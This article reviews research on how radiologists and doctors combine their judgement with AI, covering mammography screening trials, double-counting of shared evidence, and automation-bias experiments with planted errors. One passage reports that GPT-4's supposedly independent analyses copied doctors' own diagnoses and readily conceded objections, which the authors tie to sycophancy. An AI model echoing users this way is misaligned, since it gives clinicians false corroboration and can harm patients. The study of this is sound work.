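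The meeting filters out many false alarms. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* (Kerschke, Weigel and colleagues, 2021) reports that German meetings discuss up to a quarter of all examinations and dismiss most of them. The meetings recall 41 of every 1,000 women screened, and 6 of those 41 have cancer. Dutch radiologists recall only 21 per 1,000 and find cancer about as often, so some of the German recalls may be avoidable.

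Screening software gives each examination a score for how suspicious it looks and can outline the suspect area. A score above a set threshold counts as a flag. The software can enter the process at several points:

- **As an extra reader.** Its flag sends the images to the meeting, just as a radiologist's would. *ScreenTrustCAD*, a trial in Stockholm, used AI this way. In a variant that *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (2023) describes, the software adds its reading to standard double reading and flags cases for further review.
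- **As a triage tool.** It sorts examinations so that some get one human reading and others get two. The Swedish *MASAI* trial did this, and also showed radiologists the software's marks.
- **As a late prompt.** It displays a warning only after a radiologist has marked a highly suspicious image normal. Radiologists in Germany's *PRAIM* study worked with prompts of this kind.

The software's position determines whose judgement it can influence. An extra reader can't influence the radiologists' first readings if they don't see its output until the meeting. Marks that appear during reading can sway a radiologist before she has formed a view. A late prompt is the closest of these to cognitive forcing because she has already committed to an answer.

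### What the Stockholm meetings did with AI flags

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the main results of ScreenTrustCAD, which ran at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital from April 2021 to June 2022. Two radiologists and an AI system made by Lunit read the mammograms of 55,581 women, and neither radiologist could see the other readings. If any of the three flagged a woman's images, two radiologists, not necessarily the original readers, met to discuss them. At the meeting, they could see the AI's score and outlines as well as the woman's medical history. All 11 of the hospital's breast radiologists took part, with a median of 17 years' experience. Lunit reimbursed the hospital's costs.

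Every woman had all three readings, so the researchers could count the cancers that each combination of readers would have sent to the meeting and on to diagnosis. The count was 250 for two radiologists, 261 for one radiologist plus the AI, and 246 for the AI alone. One radiologist plus the AI flagged 21% more women than two radiologists did, but the meetings dismissed so many flags that recalls fell by 4%.

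The figure for the AI alone is harder to interpret because the people in the meetings that assessed its flags also knew how two radiologists had read the same images. In a clinic where only the software did the first reading, they would not have that information.

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) examines how the meetings treated flags from different sources, using the records of 54,991 women. The last column of the table is the number of cancers found divided by the number of examinations flagged.

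| Who flagged the examination | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% | 9.7 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4 |
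| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% | 28.3 |

(The recalls in the table add up to 1,353, while the paper's abstract gives a total of 1,348. A difference of five does not affect the comparisons.)

When only one reader had flagged a mammogram, the meetings were three times as likely to recall the woman if that reader was a radiologist rather than the AI. But they recalled about 29 women for each cancer found when the flag came from a radiologist, and fewer than five when it came from the AI. The pattern held for invasive cancers alone, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. Of the women recalled after an AI flag, 13% had invasive cancer, compared with about 3% of those recalled after a radiologist's flag.

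The higher cancer rate among women recalled after AI flags suggests under-reliance, but it doesn't prove that the meetings should have acted on more of the flags, because the percentages cover only the women the meetings chose to recall. Suppose the AI's 1,886 lone flags included only the 19 cancers that were found, and the rest were plainly harmless. Then the meetings picked out every cancer and were right to dismiss the other 1,800 women. Cancer would still be common among those recalled, because the meetings had been so selective.

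The number of cancers found per flag depends less on how selective the meetings were. AI flags yielded twice as many cancers per flag as lone radiologists' flags, even though the meetings recalled only a third as large a share of the women AI flagged. The AI's flags were therefore unlikely to be the poorer evidence. This measure doesn't show how many cancers the meetings dismissed, because the women they didn't recall had no further tests at the time.

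There are two fairly innocent explanations for the low recall rate. The first is that the AI may pick up signs that are less obvious to a radiologist, a caution from the researchers that AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes. Radiologists who look where the software points and see nothing may dismiss the flag without distrusting the software. The second is that when only the AI flags an image, the meeting also has two radiologists' opinions that it is normal. Dembrower and colleagues suggest in their first paper that this nudged the meetings towards dismissal. It seems reasonable to give weight to two experienced colleagues, but how much depends on whether they are likely to make the same mistake.

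### Why two readings of one image share errors

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer. Two readers each flag 80 of the cancers and 10% (990) of the 9,900 healthy women. A woman flagged by a given reader has a 7.5% chance of cancer (80 in 1,070). If the readers' mistakes are independent, both readers flag 64 of the cancers and 99 of the healthy women, so a woman with two flags has a 39% chance of cancer (64 in 163).

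Now suppose that half of each reader's false alarms come from harmless features, such as overlapping tissue, that would fool anyone looking at that image. Both readers flag the same 495 healthy women for this reason, and their remaining false alarms coincide for about 26 others. Even if they also flag the same 80 cancers, a woman flagged by both now has an 80 in 601 chance of cancer, about 13%. Each reader is as accurate as before, but their agreement is much weaker evidence because both are often reacting to the same harmless feature.

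The same thing happens when two radiologists agree that an image is normal. Suppose an AI with the same accuracy flags the image. If all three make independent mistakes, about 3 women with such images have cancer and 800 don't, so the chance of cancer is 0.4%. If the second radiologist always makes the same mistakes as the first, 16 have cancer and about 890 don't, so the chance is 1.8%. In that case, a meeting that treats the radiologists' judgments as independent would underestimate the risk by more than a factor of four.

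The Stockholm table gives an idea of where real radiologists fall between these extremes. We can count every flag that didn't lead to a cancer diagnosis as a false alarm, which is nearly right because cancer is rare. The two radiologists' false alarms coincided for 967 women, but would have coincided for fewer than 100 if they had been independent. A radiologist's false alarms coincided with the AI's for about 630 women on average, compared with about 110 expected by chance.

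The AI makes some of the same mistakes as radiologists, but fewer than radiologists share with each other. The two radiologists both flagged 29% of the women whom at least one of them had falsely flagged. For a radiologist and the AI, the corresponding share is about 15%. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports a similar overlap of 13% between the false positives of AI and radiologists.

This helps explain the most striking comparison in the table. The meetings found 9.7 cancers per 100 scans flagged by the AI and one radiologist, compared with 1.4 per 100 flagged by two radiologists but not the AI. Both groups had two votes for recall and one against, but the meetings recalled the second group more often, as if they gave more weight to a colleague's vote than to the software's. Some of the difference in cancers arises because a "normal" result from the AI was good evidence that a woman was healthy,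 so shared mistakes don't explain all of it.

### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how radiologists combine an AI's reading with their own. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. The radiologists gave a probability for each condition, which the researchers compared with the average opinion of five specialists. That average could be wrong, but most of these conditions have no definitive test.

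The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they could see its predictions, they moved their answers about 18% closer to them, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. Clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist updates her belief:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from her own reading)

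The strength of the evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the AI's output if the patient has the condition divided by its probability if the patient does not. For an ideal reasoner, *b* and *d* both equal 1. She also calculates the strength of the AI's evidence given what she has already seen, so a shadow that influenced both her reading and the AI's counts only once.

The radiologists departed from this ideal by giving the AI too little weight (*b* was smaller than *d*) and by treating its reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make a radiologist's decisions worse, because she still moves in the right direction, only not far enough. But if she counts shared evidence twice, she can overshoot and end up further from the right answer than she started.

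AI predictions that a condition was very unlikely helped radiologists, while predictions of intermediate probability did harm. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been uncertain without them, but on average hurt those who had been highly confident that a condition was absent. These gains and losses cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, given how radiologists used the predictions, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. If radiologists learned to combine the predictions properly with their own judgment, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI.

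The experiment used an older academic model, and each radiologist worked alone, so its figures don't carry over to a screening meeting. Still, participants in a meeting also have to combine readings of the same image. In a 2025 editorial, Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the paper, and Eric Topol argued for clearly separating the roles of AI and radiologists. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Rajpurkar said in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

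### When the AI's reading is wrong

There is also good evidence for dependence. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, ran double reading and consensus discussions on old mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Three radiologists shared the work, going through all the images first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it. The software was a Lunit system, as in Stockholm, but these readers saw its score and marks during their first assessment.

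With the AI, the discussions caught 16 previously missed cancers but missed 39 that had previously been caught. Sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, fell from 81% to 75%, but specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, rose substantially, from 67% to 86%. The average time to read an examination fell from 21 to 13 seconds.

After seeing the AI's output, the first and second readers withdrew a total of 168 suspicions from their individual readings and added only 6. Of the withdrawn suspicions, 57 were about women who had cancer. The radiologists were more likely to withdraw a suspicion when the signs were subtle, such as a slight distortion of the tissue, than when they had noticed several signs or a conspicuous one.

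The consensus discussion offered little protection against this. If both first readers drop a suspicion because of the same AI output, the case never reaches the meeting, and the people who discuss the cases that do reach it can see the output too. A single software error can therefore affect every stage of a process that appears to have several independent checks.

The 6-point loss is not a valid estimate for ordinary screening, because half of these women had cancer, compared with about one in 200 in Stockholm, while the software's threshold had been set for normal screening. The radiologists had become unusually suspicious during the first session, probably because they kept finding cancers, and with the AI their judgments moved back towards its more conservative settings. The AI session also always came second, so the order may have affected the result.

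*The message matters* summarises research in which correct computer prompts reduced the number of missed cancers. When the software failed to mark a cancer or marked the wrong place, people missed more cancers than they would have without it. Wrong prompts also led to more false alarms. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cite reports that less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

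The Stockholm meetings deferred to the AI less readily. They recalled 360 of the 629 women whom both radiologists had flagged and the AI had not. The radiologists had recorded their suspicions without seeing the AI's output, so the meetings had an independent human opinion to defend. That opinion was mostly wrong here, because only nine of the women had cancer.

### Prompts after the first reading in Germany

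*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. German consensus conferences include at least the two initial readers and a head radiologist, so readers who disagreed about an image discuss it directly. About 12% of examinations went to a conference.

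The software, made by a Berlin company called Vara, tagged more than half of all examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% of examinations it scored as most suspicious. If a radiologist marked one of these as unsuspicious, an alert appeared with the suspect area outlined, and she had to confirm or change her answer.

The AI group contained 260,739 women, for whom at least one radiologist had used the software. The safety net was active for 3,959 of them, and its alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted the alert in 1,077 of these (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

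In Germany, about 24% of the AI's alerts led to a recall, whereas the meetings in Stockholm recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged. The German software raised alerts only for the most suspicious cases, so its alerts may have been more convincing. The German radiologist was also reconsidering her own reading rather than overruling two colleagues. Radiologists seem to have taken the alerts seriously, since they spent a median of 99 seconds on a safety-net examination, compared with 16 seconds on one tagged normal.

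Eisemann and colleagues say these 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, but the other reader might have flagged some of the same images. Nobody yet knows what happened to the women in the 1,156 examinations where the radiologist rejected the alert. Those rejections may have spared healthy women a recall or left cancers undetected.

Radiologists contributed less on examinations that the software tagged as normal. They still sent 8,032 of these to a conference and recalled 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancer. So 99% of these recalls were unnecessary, but 20 women were diagnosed earlier because of them. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged images, recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI, instead of 2.5% lower, and the increase in cancers found would have fallen only from 17.6% to 16.7%. Whether finding 20 cancers justifies nearly 1,900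 unnecessary recalls and the time spent reading the images depends on values and on what else the radiologists could do with that time.

The 17.6% increase should be interpreted with some caution because PRAIM wasn't randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tags before choosing. Some read the normal-tagged images in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this because the AI viewer lacked a useful zoom function for part of the study, and because a consensus conference ran more smoothly if everyone had annotated the images in the same program.

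As a result, the control group contained more suspicious images. Before correction, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 6.0. The researchers then gave more weight to examinations that had a similar chance of ending up in either group, given who read them and how the AI had tagged them. The weighted rates were 6.7 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a relative difference of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%).

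The correction therefore more than doubled the apparent benefit. It was not in the original analysis plan, and Vara employees co-wrote the paper. But the correction addresses a bias that clearly existed, the result held in many alternative analyses, and a test with a placebo in place of the AI found almost no effect. The 204 cancers found after accepted alerts also come to about 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the estimated gain of 1.0. The evidence that the software helped radiologists find more cancers is reasonably good, though I trust the exact percentage less.

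Finding more cancers doesn't always benefit the women screened. More than half of the estimated increase in detected cancers came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never have caused harm, so some women may have surgery they don't need. The estimated increase in invasive cancers was 0.4 per 1,000, with an interval that includes zero.

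### Cancers that appear between screenings

Following the women for longer helps to separate useful early detection from overdiagnosis. If AI-supported screening catches dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round.

The MASAI trial is the best test so far. It avoided the selection problem in PRAIM by randomly assigning 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The software determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination, and marked suspicious findings for them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

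| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The count of interval cancers was lower with AI support, but the trial did not establish that AI support reduced them. The ratio of the interval-cancer rate with AI support to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the real effect could be anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of almost a fifth. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse, and it did so while cutting the number of readings by 44%.

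The increase in sensitivity is statistically clearer (p = 0.031). Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise when screening finds more cancers even if interval cancers don't fall. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, which matches the 29% increase the university reports. That is 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers.

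Some of the other 65 or so cancers would probably have been found at the next round, so those women benefited from an earlier diagnosis, while others might never have caused trouble. Sensitivity also rose when only invasive cancers were counted, so harmless in-situ disease is unlikely to explain the whole gain. MASAI compared the whole procedure with standard practice, so it can't show how well the radiologists judged the AI's marks, or whether they would have done better with a different arrangement.

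The same kind of follow-up could settle the question that ScreenTrustCAD left open. The Stockholm meetings decided not to recall 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged. At the rate in MASAI's control group, about three of them would have an interval cancer within two years, though a somewhat higher number would be unsurprising because the AI had flagged them. A more useful comparison is with the 1,595 women whom the meetings did not recall after only one radiologist had flagged them, and AuntMinnie reports that the researchers plan to make it. If cancer turns out to be much more common in the AI's group, the meetings were too quick to dismiss the AI's flags.

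## Doctors and language models examining the same patient case

A doctor who consults a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, asks a much broader question than radiologists at a consensus meeting, who decide whether to recall a woman for more tests. She pastes in a patient's history, examination findings and test results. The model returns several possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and a list of next steps, and she can then challenge its answers. She has more to check than she would with a risk score, but also more chances to find a mistake, because a wrong diagnosis may come with a reason she can see is wrong.

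In most experiments, the doctor and the model read the same written case, called a vignette. The doctor can't examine or question the patient, so she has no information that the model lacks.

Early results were discouraging. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared doctors given access to GPT-4 with doctors using conventional resources. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points above the doctors without it, according to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. One proposed explanation was that the doctors didn't know how to prompt the model well. Another, described in the review, is that doctors often dismiss correct suggestions in favour of their first impressions and accept wrong ones that match those impressions.

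### How the "tool to teammate" trial arranged the consultation

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether a more structured consultation would help. They left GPT-4 itself unchanged but wrote it a long system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. Seventy American doctors took part, nearly all in internal medicine and more than half still in specialist training. Each had an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients. The vignettes were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

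The researchers randomly assigned sessions of up to five doctors to one of two procedures. In the first, the AI gave a second opinion:

1. The doctor reads the case and writes down three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. She may use Google or medical references, but no AI.
2. She pastes the case and her answers into the system.
3. The model produces its own analysis, with five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps. Its instructions tell it to do this before considering hers.
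4. A table sets the two analyses side by side. It shows whether each diagnosis came from the doctor, the AI or both, with a short critique of the evidence.
5. She can question the AI in open conversation, and then has to keep or revise her answers.

In the other procedure, the AI gave its opinion first. The doctor pasted in only the case, read the AI's analysis and then wrote her answers. She could ask for the comparison table, but it did not appear automatically, so the two procedures differed in more than who gave an opinion first.

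| | Cases scored | Average score | Gain over doctors without AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 146 | 75% | |
| AI as second opinion | 146 | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI as first opinion | 108 | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% | |

(The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which seems to be the median.)

Both procedures helped the doctors, but neither showed complementarity, because doctors with the AI did no better than the AI alone. Having the AI go first came out 3.0 points ahead, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it can't show which order is better overall.

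The scores for doctors without AI come from the first answers of the second-opinion group, not from a separate group, so the rise from 75% to 82% reflects a second look at the case as well as the AI's advice. These doctors also knew that help was coming and might have put less effort into their first answers. Any such effect was probably small, since doctors in the earlier trial had a median score of 74% on the same vignettes without AI.

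The scores also measure more than whether the diagnosis was right. Of the 19 points available for a case, 15 were for listing plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against them, two were for the final diagnosis, and two were for the next steps. A score of 85% therefore doesn't mean a doctor correctly diagnosed 85% of her patients.

The last four points matter most to a patient, and the order of opinions seemed to affect doctors' scores on them. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who saw it second (95% interval 1.1 to 16). But this was a secondary outcome, and the researchers call the trial exploratory.

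In the second-opinion group, these scores rose in 52 cases after the doctor saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. That is a good result overall, but the advice can also do harm. Nearly all the doctors in both groups said that seeing the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses, so their confidence probably wouldn't have helped anyone identify those 12 cases.

### When the AI has already seen the doctor's answer

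Having the doctor answer first keeps the AI from influencing her judgement, but it means her answer can influence the AI's analysis. During the sessions, the facilitator noticed that the AI's supposedly independent analyses seemed to follow the doctors' answers. The team then compared 29 cases from each group, using two of the vignettes.

In 48% of the second-opinion cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. When the model had received only the vignette, its list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses for the same case 3% of the time. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample is small, but the difference in diagnoses is too large to attribute to chance.

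Telling the model to analyse the case first couldn't prevent this, because the doctor's answers were already in its input. Everett and colleagues connect the finding to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Training may encourage sycophancy, because people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer ones that agree with them.

A doctor who sees "both" next to her diagnosis in the table will naturally take it as support from a second reader. If the AI's list partly copies her own, that support is much weaker evidence, just as agreement between two radiologists is weaker evidence when they share false alarms. She also gets fewer new ideas, since an AI that lists five diagnoses and repeats her three can add only two. A simple fix, which the trial didn't test, would be to send the model the case alone, save its analysis, and only then show it the doctor's answers.

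Conversation has a similar weakness. In one first-opinion case, the AI's analysis described a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C) as having a fever. The doctor checked the shared record and correctly objected that the vignette didn't say so, and the model immediately agreed and thanked her. But a model that agrees this readily may also agree when the doctor is wrong, so its agreement is weak evidence that her objection was sound.

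### Errors planted in the advice

GPT-4's advice on these vignettes was mostly good, so doctors could do well by accepting it. To measure how often doctors catch errors, researchers need to give them advice that is known to be wrong. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran such a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

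The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes for six vignettes. Half of the doctors could consult ordinary ChatGPT-4o recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. The doctors did not have to read or follow the recommendations. About 70% of participants in each group consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

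Doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors with flawed advice. The difference reported in the preprint after statistical adjustment was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors with sound advice also ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice.

These averages include the three vignettes for which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap in first-choice diagnoses on the other three must have been about 29 points. By this rough estimate, doctors ranked the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. That rate may be this high partly because some of them never looked at the advice.

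The trial had no group without AI, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from flawed advice lowering scores and how much from sound advice raising them. If doctors would have scored 80% unaided, for example, sound advice raised their score by about 5 points and the flawed set lowered it by about 7. If they would have scored 73%, the flawed set did no net harm, and the entire gap is help that the doctors who received it missed. An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, studied access to a language model among 60 doctors with AI training. A group without access would also have been useful in the trial with planted errors.

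### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to Qazi's team that the trial's result resembles the ordinary effect of false information. A doctor who reads a wrong laboratory value, or hears a plausible but mistaken opinion from a senior colleague, will also make more errors. Automation bias is the more specific claim that the machine made the difference, and to show it, a trial would have to compare the effect of the machine's errors with that of the same errors from another source. Both groups in this trial received their advice from ChatGPT-4o, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva.

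A better experiment would give doctors identical passages of advice, some sound and some with planted errors, and randomly label each passage as coming from an AI or an experienced colleague. If errors lowered scores by 15 points under the AI label and by 5 under the colleague's, doctors would be trusting the machine too much compared with a person. An equal loss under both labels would mean that the label had no effect. Another group, given no advice, would show whether the advice left doctors worse off than working alone.

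Researchers should also record whether doctors opened a reference or reread the case before accepting the advice. Being misled despite careful checking is a different problem from not checking, but both may lead to the same final answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that the assured language of generative models makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly.

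This dispute matters to someone running a clinic because the answer affects which remedy makes sense, even though the patient gets the wrong diagnosis either way. Warnings about AI might help if doctors trust machines more than people, but if doctors have trouble with any convincing mistake, they need a way to check the content. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, which discusses an earlier study, reports that physicians could not effectively filter out inaccurate advice. It also points out that designers can change an AI system, whereas nobody can regulate the advice that physicians give each other.

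### Warnings, traffic lights and explanations

A later trial tested one such warning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training each diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also received a nudge that showed them ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and rated the accuracy of its recommendation on the current case with a number and a traffic-light colour. The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families.

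Doctors who got the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, although the interval includes effects too small to matter much. The result does not show that the nudge undid half of the 14-point gap in the earlier trial, because this trial used advice from a newer model and had no group that received only sound recommendations.

Because doctors received the two parts together, the trial also can't show which one worked. The traffic light seems the more likely cause because, unlike the general accuracy figure, it gives doctors a reason to doubt some recommendations more than others. But it is more than a nudge, because it gives the doctor evidence from three additional AI systems about whether the advice is right.

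How well the ratings would work outside the experiment depends on whether the models that produce them make the same mistakes as the adviser. Other models may easily detect an error that researchers insert by hand into good advice. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on much the same text may well agree with it, and the doctor would see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis. Red lights on correct advice could also raise the false override rate. A useful follow-up would test the ratings on ChatGPT's own errors and report separately how doctors treated sound and flawed advice.

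Explanations, which could help doctors judge a model's reasons, did not improve clinicians' accuracy by a statistically significant amount in an earlier trial described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Accuracy fell to 61.7% when clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased model, and was 63.9% when the predictions came with explanations.

### Who should answer first

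In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) studied explanations and the order of advice together. In two experiments, 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with help from an AI. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of a study, reports that written explanations from a language model made members of the public more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did.

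Experience doesn't always protect doctors from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible, which may partly explain why even the experts followed it so often.

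Xu's team also found that people deferred to the AI more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own opinion. Physicians did too, especially when the recommendation came with a language model's explanation. This seems to conflict with the "tool to teammate" trial, in which doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did at least as well as the others. Both results make sense if doctors who see the AI's advice first accept more of it, which helps when the advice is good and hurts when it is bad.

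Suppose doctors who see the AI's answer first catch 30% of its errors and wrongly reject 2% of its correct advice, while doctors who commit to their own answer first catch 50% and wrongly reject 8%. If the AI errs in 10% of cases, accuracy is 91.2% when doctors see its answer first and 87.8% when they commit to their own first. If the AI errs in 40% of cases, the figures are 70.8% and 75.2%. The two procedures are equally accurate when the AI errs in about 23% of cases.

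The rates in this example are invented, and the formula assumes only two options. With more options, a doctor who rejects one wrong diagnosis may choose another wrong one, so making her answer first would help less than the example suggests. Still, to choose the best order, a hospital needs to know roughly how often its AI is wrong on the kind of patient it treats.

Cognitive forcing became a popular proposal after Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos argued in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that it can reduce over-reliance on AI. A study from November 2026 suggests that it doesn't always help even when the AI is usually wrong, which is when it might be expected to help most.

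### Doctors who didn't notice the machine getting worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, reports a study in which researchers asked 48 physicians to classify heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, they also mismatched the audio and visual cues. These figures come from Neely's (2026) summary of the study in *A human in the loop is not a control*.

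The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. When the researchers asked them directly, 37.5% reported that the AI had deteriorated, but just 12.5% had mentioned it unprompted. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, likewise found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

The physicians' performance looks better when measured by the share of AI errors they caught. In the last block all of the AI's advice was wrong, so every correct answer was an override, and an accuracy of 58% means they caught about 58% of its errors, though few of them reported that it was failing. In the first block, where the AI was right 90% of the time, the same physicians apparently reached only 81%. They did worse than the AI when it worked well and far better when it failed completely, as would be expected of people who partly trust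 it and have some skill of their own.

One group of physicians had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer, a method called cognitive forcing. This didn't improve performance, and in the last block that group scored 52%, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. The difference may be due to chance, since two equal groups would have had only 24 people each and the summary gives no margin of error, so the evidence is too weak to conclude that cognitive forcing does harm.

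Writing down a first opinion before seeing the AI's might do no good. It gives a doctor something to compare with the AI's answer, but if she finds a heart sound hard to classify, her own answer gives her little reason to reject the AI's. Writing it down doesn't make her better at listening or help her notice that the system has broken. To notice that, she needs feedback on earlier cases, or somebody else has to monitor the system. Neely recommends that organisations plant known errors among the cases, measure how many the reviewers catch and set thresholds at which the machine must defer. The study also points towards organisations, which can monitor patterns across thousands of decisions that no single doctor sees.

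### From written cases to the clinic

Overseeing an AI could be easier or harder with a real patient than with a vignette. The doctor can examine the patient, notice shortness of breath and ask another question. This gives the doctor information the AI lacks, which might expose an error that nobody could detect from the written case. Language models may also have an advantage on vignettes because their training text often includes structured cases like these, as Everett and colleagues note. For both reasons, the experiments may underestimate what a doctor adds.

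Whoever writes a patient case has already decided which facts matter. In a consultation, the doctor has to collect them, and an early suggestion from the AI could affect what she asks. If she stops asking about chest pain because the AI has proposed a stomach problem, she never hears the answer that would have exposed the mistake. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tests a voice-based system that makes suggestions while the physician is still gathering information. It notes that most randomised trials have used static written cases or structured tasks instead.

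Doctors in the "tool to teammate" trial spent more than ten minutes on each case and were told to put quality before quantity. Doctors in a busy clinic may not be able to work this way. In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, Rohan Khera and colleagues warned that time pressure would probably compound errors from automation bias.

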